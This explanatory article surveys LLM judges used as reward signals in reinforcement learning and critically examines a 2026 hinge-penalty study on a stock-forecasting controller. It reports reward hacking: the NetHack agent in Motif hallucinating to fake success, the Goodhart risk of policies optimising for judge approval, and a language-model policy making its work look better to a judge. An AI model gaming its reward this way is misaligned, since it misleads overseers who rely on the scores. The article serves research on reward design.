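# Language-model judge scores as a penalty in reinforcement learning: the hinge design and its risks

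## How language-model judgments became reward signals

A judge penalty is a deduction from a machine-learning system's training reward, applied when a language model grades some aspect of the system's behaviour below a set minimum. The method combines reinforcement learning, which trains a system with a numerical reward, with the use of large language models to do grading that people used to do. Researchers have combined the two since 2022, at first to train chatbots and soon afterwards to train game-playing agents. The judge penalty is a late and fairly unusual example of this approach.

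In reinforcement learning, a system learns from ratings of its actions rather than from correct answers. After the system acts, it receives a number, the *reward*, that rates the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that highly rated actions become more likely. The *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into an action, and the word also refers to the system being trained. In general, each action changes the situation that follows, as a move does in chess, so training aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains to statisticians the simpler setup usually used for language models. The prompt x is the situation, the whole response y is the action, each prompt is treated separately, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model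 answers x with y.

A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game. A summary of a web post has no such scoreboard, and the standard remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to learn one from people. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, then learns to output a number r(x, y) for any single response, such that the response people preferred tends to get the higher number. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

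P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to every response's reward would leave the fit unchanged. A reward model trained this way can rank responses, but it has no built-in score that counts as good enough, which matters for any method that relies on a minimum score.

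Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, normally the same model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient τ controls how heavily that movement counts against the reward. Reward models have flaws, and without the KL term a policy may drift towards text that exploits them. This is one form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. The KL term is itself a penalty, and it applies to any movement away from the reference policy, whether or not the change is an improvement.

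### What a judge returns

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to evaluate another system's output. Its prompt contains the material to evaluate, a description of a good output, and the required answer format. The answer may be a preference between two responses, a score on a scale, or a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion in a list.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) turned a judge's preference into a number. They showed the judge two candidate responses and read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. This gives a graded preference, such as 60 to 40, which carries more information than a bare choice. The order of the candidates also affected the answer. When the researchers swapped the two, their largest judge still chose the same position 18% of the time, and their smallest did so 56%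 of the time. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

Larger judges were also more accurate. On summaries, the largest judge agreed with human preferences in 78.0% of cases and the smallest in 62.7%. Human annotators agree with one another on that dataset about 73 to 77% of the time, so the largest judge was already near the highest agreement the data allow.

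### From preferences to a reward model

The first well-known method for turning a language model's judgments into rewards used a reward model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless, using written principles, the "constitution", instead of human labels for harm. Before reinforcement learning, the model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and supervised training on the rewrites gave it a better starting point.

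The assistant wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harm. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both responses, and one of 16 principles drawn at random, in the form of a multiple-choice question about which response was better. It assigned a probability to each option. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and used them to train a preference model (their name for a reward model). The preference model gives a single response a score, which served as the reward. The feedback model's judgments therefore influenced the policy only through the preference model, which had learned to imitate them.

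A policy can be sensitive to the scale of its judge's scores. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels drifted into more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 led to better behaviour, although it discarded most of the information about the judge's confidence.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human harm labels. These workers had instructions to prefer, among equally harmless answers, one that engaged with the question over one that dodged it. The human harm labels came from an earlier period, when workers picked the less harmful answer without that instruction and so probably rewarded dodging. Part of the gap may therefore come from the change in instructions, which makes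 the comparison a weaker test of AI against human feedback.

Lee and colleagues ran the cleaner comparison, training one small language model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, in two ways that differed almost only in whether human annotators or the much larger PaLM 2 Large labelled the preferences. They called the method that used the model's labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a name taken from the Anthropic work. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Human raters ranked the outputs for the first two tasks and marked each response as harmless or harmful for the third, with three raters per item. The baseline in the table is the model before reinforcement learning. Because people tend to favour longer answers, the last column shows the estimated result for responses of equal length.

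| Task and comparison | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI preferred to human feedback | 52% | 50% |
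| Harmless responses: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless responses: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: baseline | 64% | 64% |

The difference between AI and human feedback was not statistically significant on the first two tasks, but AI feedback did better on harmlessness. In summarising, the trained models wrote about 160 characters, compared with the baseline's 132. Adjusting for length considerably reduces their advantage over the baseline, but by the same amount for both methods. The researchers estimate that the judge's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

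Reward models trained on AI labels predicted new human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% versus 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% versus 76.0% on helpful dialogue). Yet the policies trained with them performed equally well. A reward signal's agreement with people before training is evidently only a loose guide to the quality of the resulting policy. These results come from small models and judges from 2023, and they now matter mostly as history, because they made AI labels a respectable substitute for human ones.

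The same study then dropped the reward model. In *direct RLAIF* the judge reads each response during training and rates it from 1 to 10. The researchers took the probability that the judge assigned to each of the ten numbers and computed the average

s(y|x) = Σᵢ i · P(i|y, x), with i running from 1 to 10,

rescaled it to lie between −1 and 1, and used it as the reward. Their motive was staleness. A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote at the beginning, and as the policy changes, its responses look less and less like anything in that material. A judge that reads every new response avoids the problem, at the price of a judge call for each one. Raters preferred direct RLAIF to the baseline in 74% of summaries. They preferred it in 60% of cases to a policy that had used the same small judge through a reward model, or 56% after the length adjustment. In helpful dialogue it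 beat the baseline 66% of the time, although there the judge and the untrained policy were the very same model.

That step changed two things. The policy now trains directly on the judge's scores, so the judge's errors enter training directly. The reward is also now a score on a scale with described end points. In Lee and colleagues' prompt, 1 is "awful" and 10 is perfect. Such a scale gives a trainer a starting point for setting a level below which any response is unacceptable.

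### Adding up verdicts on a rubric

A single score out of ten still doesn't show why the judge gave it. From 2025 onwards, much of the work turned to *rubrics*, written criteria by which a judge scores. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace this approach back through the Rule Based Rewards that Mu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to Constitutional AI. They write its general form as a weighted sum of the response's scores on each criterion. The immediate template, though, was training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and return 1 or 0. Medical advice and scientific explanations can't be checked this way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes rubric methods as replacing the yes-or-no checker with an LLM judge.

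Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the idea its best-known form at the company Scale AI. For each prompt a strong language model, with a reference answer to hand, wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items. A judge then received the prompt, a response and the rubric, and returned 1 or 0 for each item. The reward was

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is the verdict on item j and wⱼ its weight. Essential items weighed 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric has one item of each kind and a response satisfies the essential and the optional one. Its reward is 1.3 divided by 2.0, or 0.65. Training used GRPO, a method that samples several responses to one prompt (16 in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

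Gunjal and colleagues also tried a variant in which the judge received the whole rubric and returned one overall score from 1 to 10. This variant did best. Compared with a judge that gave a 1-to-10 score without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain is weaker evidence because GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader on the benchmark. A policy that had learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would gain there even if its medical advice had not improved. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the smaller gain there is more reliable evidence. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

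The explicit sum, which is more like the hinge penalty, was thus the weaker of the two. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums brittle, though easier to control and interpret. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that these sums are brittle partly because different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. In the three-item rubric above, a response that satisfies only the essential item gets 0.5, and so does a response that misses it and satisfies the other two. Their remedy treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a hidden quality, much as examiners estimate ability from test answers. A small policy trained this way scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four benchmarks than the standard GRPO comparison.

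Other variants change the kinds of criteria used or how they are checked. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rubrics in which some criteria are faults with negative weights, so a "yes" verdict lowers the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program for every criterion that code can check, such as whether the response gives a particular time, and uses the judge only for criteria that require understanding language.

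The procedure has become cheap. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026) with 402 prompts and about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, the judge cost around $12 for 50 training steps. The average rubric score in training rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and fact stayed unmet. *Judging the Judges* found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed produced meaningfully different policies.

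### Agents that do not write

The policies discussed so far produce text, but a controller or a game-playing agent produces moves or numbers, which someone must put into words before a language model can judge them. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a survey, distinguishes two uses of a language model in that setting. The model can supply a proxy reward, which replaces the usual one, or it can do reward shaping, which adds guidance to an existing reward without changing which policy is best. According to the survey, Kwon and colleagues were the first to design an agent's reward with a large language model.

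In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as a proxy reward. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective (as a few examples or a short description), a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A small program turned the model's answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. The agent had to learn which offers a particular user considered unfair. Agents trained on GPT-3's judgments made the right decision 90% of the time on average, against 67% for agents whose reward came from a conventional classifier given the same examples. In a set of simple two-player matrix games, GPT-3's labels were right only 61% of the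 time, yet the agents trained on them reached 88%. This gap was possible because of how the task was set up. Several outcomes could satisfy an objective, and a label counted as correct only if it contained no wrong outcome, while an agent needed to find just one good outcome.

A third game, a negotiation over books, hats and balls, belongs with the language cases because the agent's actions are utterances. Agents trained with the language model's reward negotiated in the requested style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained with the true reward. Ten volunteers each picked a negotiating style and rated how well agents matched it. Agents trained in the chosen style averaged 3.7 out of 5, and agents trained in the opposite style averaged 1.6. The games are small, and Kwon and colleagues list the yes-or-no reward as a limitation of the method.

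*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a far harder environment, NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster that prints short messages such as "The door opens." *Motif* showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, an open language model, and asked which was the better sign for a player. As in Constitutional AI, the preferences trained a reward model, but this one scored a single message. The agent chose moves based on the game screen, including the messages, and wrote no text. Its reward was α₁ times the learned reward plus α₂ times the game's own. With α₂ at zero, the agent still collected more game points than an agent trained directly on those points, and it collected even more with both terms.

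Combining the learned reward with the game's own reward also caused a failure. One task rewards the agent for finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With both rewards the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, where earlier methods without human demonstrations had made no real progress. But when the researchers watched it play, they saw that it hardly ever left the first level. It had learned to wait for a certain mould, kill it, eat the corpse, and hallucinate until a nearby monster looked like the oracle and the game registered success. An agent trained on the game's reward alone never found this exploit. The learned reward had made the agent good at surviving, which made the exploit possible. Klissarov and colleagues named this *misalignment by composition*: two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can produce bad behaviour when added together. Rewording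 the judge's prompt without changing its meaning was enough to make the agent go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle.

That evidence comes from one game and one task, but it is directly relevant to the hinge penalty, which also adds a judge's signal to an existing reward.

### The hinge penalty

Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems*, start from a policy that already has a reward of its own. Theirs adjusts two numerical settings inside a stock-forecasting system, and its reward depends mainly on how good the forecasts turn out to be. They take from RLHF the principle that language-model judgments can drive learning, and apply it by subtraction:

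R' = R − λ Σ_d w_d · max(0, θ − s_d)

R is the *task reward*, the reward the policy would receive without a judge. Each *dimension* d is an aspect of behaviour that is scored separately, such as whether the system takes less risk when markets are volatile. The *training judge*, which may be one language model or a group whose scores the trainer averages, gives each dimension a score s_d. The *threshold* θ is the lowest score that incurs no penalty. The *shortfall* is the amount by which s_d falls below θ, or zero if it doesn't. The *dimension weight* w_d sets how much each shortfall counts, and the *scaling coefficient* λ sets the size of the whole deduction relative to the task reward. The policy trains on R', which is R minus this deduction. On a scale from 1 to 5 with the threshold at 3, a score of 2 gives a shortfall of 1, a score of 2.5 gives 0.5, and scores of 3 or more give none. The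 penalty is called a *hinge* because its graph against the score slopes down to zero at θ and is flat from there on.

Like direct RLAIF, the hinge penalty uses judge scores in the reward without a reward model in between, and like rubric rewards, it takes a weighted sum over separately judged aspects. But the judge has a much smaller role. In Constitutional AI, RLAIF, rubric rewards and the experiments of Kwon and colleagues, judgments supply all or most of what the policy learns to maximise, and a better judgment always means a higher reward. Under the hinge penalty, the policy mainly learns to maximise the task reward. The judge can only lower the reward, and differences between scores above the threshold have no effect.

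*Motif* is the closest in structure to the hinge design, since it also adds a judge-derived signal to a task reward and applies a cut-off. Klissarov and colleagues set low values of the learned reward to zero, because they regarded them as noise, and kept the high ones. The hinge instead ignores high scores and penalises low ones, so it depends on the judge being right about bad behaviour in particular. It also differs from reward shaping in the strict sense, which leaves the best policy unchanged, because a hinge penalty is meant to change that policy. Wherever the behaviour with the highest task reward scores below θ on some dimension, λ and the weights determine how much task reward is worth giving up to reduce the penalty.

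## A stock-forecasting controller trained with judge penalties

In May 2026, Al Ridhawi and colleagues tested the hinge penalty on a system that predicts the closing share prices of 20 large American companies. Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026) had presented the system without the penalty in March, in *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers*, to address a common weakness of forecasting models, which often do well in quiet markets and badly in turbulent ones.

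### The system and its controller

Each day's forecast comes out of a chain of decisions. First, an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them, processes the day's prices, trading volumes and related indicators. It learned only from calm days, so a large reconstruction error means that the day looks unusual. If the error exceeds a cut-off, the system labels the day anomalous. Two forecasting networks then predict the price. One learned from normal days. The other learned from unusual days, and it also receives information such as the level of market volatility and the dates of earnings announcements. The final forecast mixes the two:

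forecast = α · normal forecast + (1 − α) · event forecast

The number α, here called the blend, lies between 0 and 1.

The policy is a small controller with two outputs. Every day it can move the cut-off and the blend, each by at most 0.1 in either direction. Its inputs are the recent reconstruction errors, market volatility, the previous day's forecasting results and its own current settings. It learned by Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning method suited to actions that are quantities rather than choices from a list. In SAC one network proposes an action and two others estimate the long-run reward that will follow, while a bonus for randomness stops the first network from settling on a habit too early. The daily task reward was

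R = −RMSE − 0.5 · (1 − DA) − 0.1 · |change in cut-off|

RMSE (root-mean-square error) measures the typical size of forecast errors in units that make different stocks comparable. DA (directional accuracy) is the share of forecasts that correctly predict whether a price will rise or fall. The last term discourages the controller from moving the cut-off back and forth.

The researchers trained the system on data from 1982 to 2010, tuned it on validation data from 2011 to 2016, and tested it on data from January 2017 to March 2025. In March they reported an average one-day error of 0.59% of the price, compared with 0.68% for the same system with the cut-off and the blend held fixed.

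### What the judges read

Al Ridhawi and colleagues gave the judges a log of every decision. Each day's record contains the price, the trading volume, a sentiment score and the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in the American stock market. It also contains the reconstruction error, the cut-off, the label, the blend, the controller's two adjustments and the forecast, as well as the system's average error and directional accuracy over the previous 20 days. An episode is five consecutive days, because the judges could not tell from a single day whether the controller reacted to a shock, and in pilot runs they agreed more on five-day episodes than on three-day or ten-day ones.

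The judges scored every episode on six dimensions from 1 ("fundamentally flawed") to 5 ("exemplary"). A score of 3 meant acceptable behaviour with identifiable weaknesses. The last column gives the average scores before any penalty. For routing, adaptation and risk calibration, these averages come from situations where the controller did poorly: days near the cut-off, days after repeated errors, and transitions between calm and turbulent markets.

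| Dimension | Behaviour that earns a high score | Starting average |
|---|---|---|
| Regime detection | The label changes within a day of a change in the market | 3.8 |
| Routing | The blend fits the label, and stays near the middle when the label is uncertain | 2.6 |
| Adaptation | Adjustments come within one or two days and in proportion to the change | 2.4 |
| Risk calibration | The system is cautious in volatile markets and confident in calm ones | 2.1 |
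| Strategy coherence | Decisions don't contradict one another, for example by labelling a day anomalous and then relying on the normal forecast | 3.4 |
| Error recovery | Corrections follow a large error within two days, and forecasts improve | 3.2 |

GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as the training judges, and each read every episode separately. The prompt told them to summarise the market, examine each decision in light of the information the system had at the time, point out failures, and only then give scores. They had to justify each score by citing the log. For any score below 3, a judge could add one of 12 failure labels, and the label determined which of the controller's two outputs received the penalty. The researchers averaged the three judges' scores. The whole evaluation cost about $180.

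In one episode, the VIX rose from 18 to 29 over five days. The blend was still at 0.75, strongly favouring the normal forecast, on a day when the VIX had passed 25, and it fell to 0.42 only the next day. GPT 5.4 scored risk calibration 2 because of the delay. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted the same delay but considered it acceptable given the VIX's daily noise, and gave a 3. With the threshold at 3, only GPT 5.4's score would bring a penalty.

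### One cycle and one penalty

The penalty applied only for short periods. In each cycle, the controller ran for 40 trading days, the judges scored the resulting episodes, and the controller trained for 10 epochs (rounds of training) on the reduced reward. The researchers then switched the penalty off until the next evaluation. They ran three consecutive cycles, covering 120 trading days ending in late 2016, and then froze the controller.

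The starting averages show how large a penalty could be. Risk calibration, routing and adaptation fall short of the threshold by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. Their dimension weights are 0.55, 0.59 and 0.58, which are the correlations between each dimension's scores and later investment performance. With λ at 0.15, a value chosen by trying five candidates on validation data, the hinge penalty is

0.15 × (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.4 + 0.58 × 0.6) = 0.15 × 1.079 ≈ 0.16

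The other three dimensions score above 3 and add nothing to the penalty. Risk calibration accounts for nearly half of the total penalty. In March, Al Ridhawi and colleagues reported an average RMSE of 0.82 and an average directional accuracy of 72%. A day with those values has a task reward of about −0.96, which the penalty would lower by roughly a sixth of its magnitude.

### Tests of the judges

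Before relying on the scores, Al Ridhawi and colleagues checked whether the judges could tell the six dimensions apart. They took logged episodes and corrupted only the part of the record that belonged to one dimension. The score for that dimension fell by 1.6 to 2.4 points, while the other scores moved by 0.32 points on average. In one case, they reversed the labels so that five turbulent days appeared as normal, even though the reconstruction error was well above the cut-off on all five. Claude 4.6 Opus gave regime detection a 1 but still gave routing a 3, because a blend of 0.55 remained reasonable.

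This is good evidence that the judges read the logs and assign a fault to the right dimension. But planted faults are easy to spot. For example, a few lines of code could find a label of "normal" next to an error above the cut-off. A controller changes in small steps during training, and the test doesn't show how well the judges can tell a slightly better decision from a slightly worse one.

Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 across the dimensions for the three judges. The abstract mentions only the 0.85. Agreement was lower on risk calibration and error recovery, which leave more room for interpretation, and risk calibration also had the lowest starting score. In a smaller check, GPT 5.4 scored 60 episodes with three differently worded prompts, and its scores differed by 0.14 points on average.

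The three judges could agree and still be wrong, because language models can share a blind spot. No human expert graded the episodes, but the researchers did compare the scores with later performance. Over 200 episodes from the validation period, GPT 5.4's combined score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) over the following 20 trading days. That is a strong correlation, but the judges also saw the system's average error over the previous 20 days. If good and bad spells tend to last, a judge could predict the next month fairly well from that number alone. Comparing the 0.72 with the correlation between past error and later performance would show how much the judges' reasoning adds. The 20-day periods after neighbouring episodes also overlap, so the 200 episodes provide fewer than 200 independent observations.

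### Scores and forecasts after three cycles

All three weak dimensions passed the threshold by the end, and the forecasts improved at the same time. The table gives the figures for the validation period.

| | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk calibration | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Routing | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Adaptation | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| One-day error | 0.61% | 0.57% | 0.55% | 0.54% |
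| Directional accuracy | 71% | 73% | 74% | 74% |

The other three dimensions changed by less than 0.2 points. According to Al Ridhawi and colleagues, the controller now moves the blend towards the event forecast as soon as the reconstruction error starts to rise, and keeps the blend between about 0.4 and 0.6 when the error is near the cut-off.

Part of the rise in scores may have come from the market rather than from the training. The three starting averages are identical to the controller's average scores in high-volatility episodes over the whole validation period. In low-volatility episodes, the same controller with no penalty already averaged 3.4 for risk calibration, 3.8 for routing and 3.7 for adaptation, very close to the final 3.5, 3.7 and 3.6. The market was also quiet during the cycles. If the 120 days ended in December 2016, they began in early July, and the VIX peaked at 22.51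 between July and December, according to the monthly highs in ConvexTrade's *VIX Index in 2016*. The judges' prompt treats a VIX above 25 as a sign of an anomalous market.

The gradual climb suggests that calm conditions aren't the whole explanation. The first cycle would have been just as calm as the third, yet its risk calibration averaged only 2.7. Scoring the old controller on the same 120 days would show how much the training contributed.

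The test period offers a fairer comparison because the old and new controllers ran on identical data with no further training. The one-day error fell from 0.61% to 0.54%, a relative reduction of 11.5%, and directional accuracy rose from 71% to 74%. The Sharpe ratio improved by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.2% to 27.4%. Forecasts for five and 20 days ahead improved by 10.8% and 8.6%. One-day error fell more in volatile episodes (17.3%) than in calm ones (7.8%), which fits the judges' finding that the controller behaved worst in volatile markets. The larger reduction is still a little surprising, because the fine-tuning probably included hardly any volatile days.

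A controller might improve from extra training alone, so Al Ridhawi and colleagues also gave one the same amount of extra training with λ set to 0. They compared its test-period errors with those of the other versions, using a statistical procedure that discards forecasters until none of those left is clearly worse than the rest. The procedure kept the controllers from cycles 2 and 3 at the 90% level and rejected the λ = 0 version at the 99% level. This is the best evidence in the study that the penalty itself had an effect.

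The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers give a test statistic for the λ = 0 controller but not its forecasting error, so the size of the difference is unknown. Second, that statistic (11.62) is larger than the one for the original controller (9.07), which hints that extra training without the penalty was useless or even harmful, although such statistics also depend on how much the errors vary. If the extra training did harm the λ = 0 controller, the penalized controller could beat it without having improved much.

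The second weakness is that setting λ to 0 removes both the judges' scores and the change to the reward. A change to the reward that had nothing to do with good judgment might also have improved the blend. Al Ridhawi and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, and in a shorter version they concede that the results don't exclude a benefit from "generic SAC re-training under a modified reward signal". A run with the judges' scores shuffled among episodes would test this directly, because it would keep the size of the penalties but break their link to the episodes the judges scored.

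### Figures that do not fit together

Several of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. Most conspicuously, the validation and test results are the same. In both periods the error falls from 0.61% to 0.54% and directional accuracy rises from 71% to 74%. The cycles ran in late 2016, whereas the test period includes the crash of early 2020 and the falling market of 2022. Forecast errors depend heavily on market conditions; in March, Al Ridhawi and colleagues reported an error of 0.52% when volatility was low and 0.85% when it was high. The four matching figures could be a coincidence, but a mix-up between the two periods is at least as likely. Some benchmark results reported as test figures in March also reappear as validation figures in May.

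The baseline's reported errors also differ between the two studies. The May study uses the unaltered March system as its baseline, on the same stocks and test period. The baseline's one-day error is 0.61% in May, compared with 0.59% in March, while its five-day and 20-day errors are slightly lower (1.02% and 1.52%, compared with 1.05% and 1.55%). The RMSE is 0.82 in both. Retraining could produce small differences like these, but they matter when the effect is small. The reduction to 0.54% is 11.5% when measured from the May figure and 8.5% when measured from the March figure.

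The reported amounts of data are also inconsistent. Al Ridhawi and colleagues give two different counts of the episodes in each volatility group. They say the test period has 2,267 trading days, but it lasts eight and a quarter years, which would contain only about 2,080 at 252 trading days a year, the number ConvexTrade lists for 2016. For the fall in one-day error, they report a paired t-statistic of 4.82 and an effect size of 0.31. The effect size is usually defined as the t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so these figures imply about 240 pairs, roughly a tenth of the stated number of days.

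Another test statistic has the wrong sign. The researchers subtract the new controller's squared errors from the old one's, so an improvement should give a positive value, but they report −7.83 and interpret it as an improvement. They attribute the sentiment scores to news headlines in one passage and to posts on X in another. They also mention an archive of judge scores for the whole test period, although they say they ran the judge only on validation data.

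Most of these look like reporting errors, and none proves that the penalty failed. But together they make the second decimal place of the results hard to trust, which matters because the whole gain in one-day error is 0.07 percentage points.

A bigger doubt concerns the forecasts themselves, because daily changes in stock prices are very hard to predict. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) tested many forecasting methods on daily stock returns from around the world. On American stocks, a strong conventional model predicted the direction correctly about 51% of the time and explained practically none of the variation in returns. Even so, trading on its forecasts would have earned more than 40% a year before costs. The controller study reports predicting the direction correctly 74% of the time. Its final RMSE is 0.74, against 1.51 for a forecast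 that tomorrow's price will equal today's. The square of that ratio is about 0.24, which implies that the system explains about three quarters of the variation in daily price changes.

The two studies measure slightly different things. Rahimikia and colleagues predicted returns in excess of the interest on safe assets, for a far broader set of companies. The 20 companies in the controller study all come from the present-day S&P 500 index, so firms that have since failed are missing. Al Ridhawi and colleagues acknowledged in March that this may make prices look more predictable than they are. Rising prices can also make a forecaster look more accurate. In *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026), a benchmark of another forecasting model, accuracy looked high at long horizons only because most stocks went up. At 128 steps ahead on one set of stocks, the model was right 63% of the time, while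 always answering "up" was right 71% of the time. This effect is much smaller over a single day. Always answering "up" would have been right 54% of the time in the controller study's test period, which leaves most of the reported accuracy unexplained.

Results this far above the norm may mean that information from the future leaked into the forecasts. The researchers took precautions, such as scaling each day's data using only past figures. Checking whether these precautions worked would require the code, which is available only on request. The price data are public, but X's terms prevent the researchers from sharing the sentiment data. A leak would affect both the old and new controllers, so comparing them could still show that the penalty had an effect. But the comparison would provide little evidence of how large that effect would be when forecasting under real conditions.

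### The Goodhart risk

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Al Ridhawi and colleagues list this risk among their limitations, writing that the system could "optimize for LLM approval rather than genuine task performance". They give several reasons to think it did not. Every gain in the judges' scores came with better forecasts, and the dimensions without a penalty stayed stable. Feedback also helped over a range of λ values rather than at a single setting. The penalty was active only in short corrective periods, which they regard as a structural safeguard. They still consider the risk a theoretical concern for longer runs and for systems whose behaviour is unlike anything in the judges' training data.

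The forecasts are the strongest of these reasons, because the judges have no influence on stock prices. The rising scores are much weaker evidence, because the same three models supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, with no separate reference judge. The controller's learned behaviour also follows the rubric closely. The researchers' routing criteria call for a blend near 0.5 when the label is uncertain, and the trained controller keeps the blend between 0.4 and 0.6 in just those cases. That would raise the score whether or not it improved the forecasts.

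The trial was also brief, at three cycles of 10 epochs, and this policy had little room to mislead a judge. It controls two numbers, each within a narrow range, and its log plainly records what it did. A language model in the same position writes the text that the judge reads, so it can make the same work look better.

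## What the hinge and its threshold do to the objective

The hinge penalty reads as a punishment for low scores, but one line of algebra turns it into a reward for high scores that stops growing at the threshold. For any score s,

−max(0, θ − s) = min(s, θ) − θ

When s is below θ, both sides equal s − θ. When s is at or above θ, both sides equal zero. The formula for the training reward then becomes

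R' = R + λ Σ_d w_d · min(s_d, θ) − λθ Σ_d w_d

The last term is a constant, so in most settings it doesn't affect what the policy learns. The middle term is an ordinary judge reward, like the one in direct RLAIF, but capped at θ.

Below the threshold θ, a higher score increases the reward by as much as it would under a plain judge reward, whether the policy improves its behaviour or merely impresses the judge. The threshold limits the total gain. For the stock controller, raising risk calibration from 2.1 to θ was worth about 0.07 of reward, while raising it to a perfect 5 would have been worth 0.24 without the threshold. Once every score is at or above θ, the policy trains on the task reward alone until a score drops below θ again.

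### Other shapes of penalty

The table compares the hinge with three alternatives at θ = 3, before multiplying by λ and the weights. The uncapped column is the plain judge reward written as a penalty, so a negative number there is a bonus.

| Score | Hinge | Uncapped | Squared hinge | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
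| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of a penalty, meaning how much one more point of score reduces it, determines where training pushes hardest. The uncapped penalty has the same slope everywhere, so a policy can make up for a 1 on one dimension with a 5 on another of equal weight. The hinge prevents this because raising a score above 3 doesn't reduce the penalty any further. The squared hinge has a slope of 4 at a score of 1 but only 0.2 at 2.9, so it pushes hard against behaviour that scores far below 3 and barely at all against behaviour that scores just below it. A yes/no penalty stays the same as the score rises from 1 to 2.9, then drops to zero at 3.

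Al Ridhawi and colleagues chose the linear hinge because they expected a squared or exponential penalty to become destabilisingly large. They report no test of this, and at their own starting averages a squared penalty would have been smaller than the linear one. All three shortfalls were below 1, so with the same λ and weights, squaring them would have given a penalty of about 0.11 instead of 0.16. Squaring increases the penalty on a score only when that score is more than one point below the threshold.

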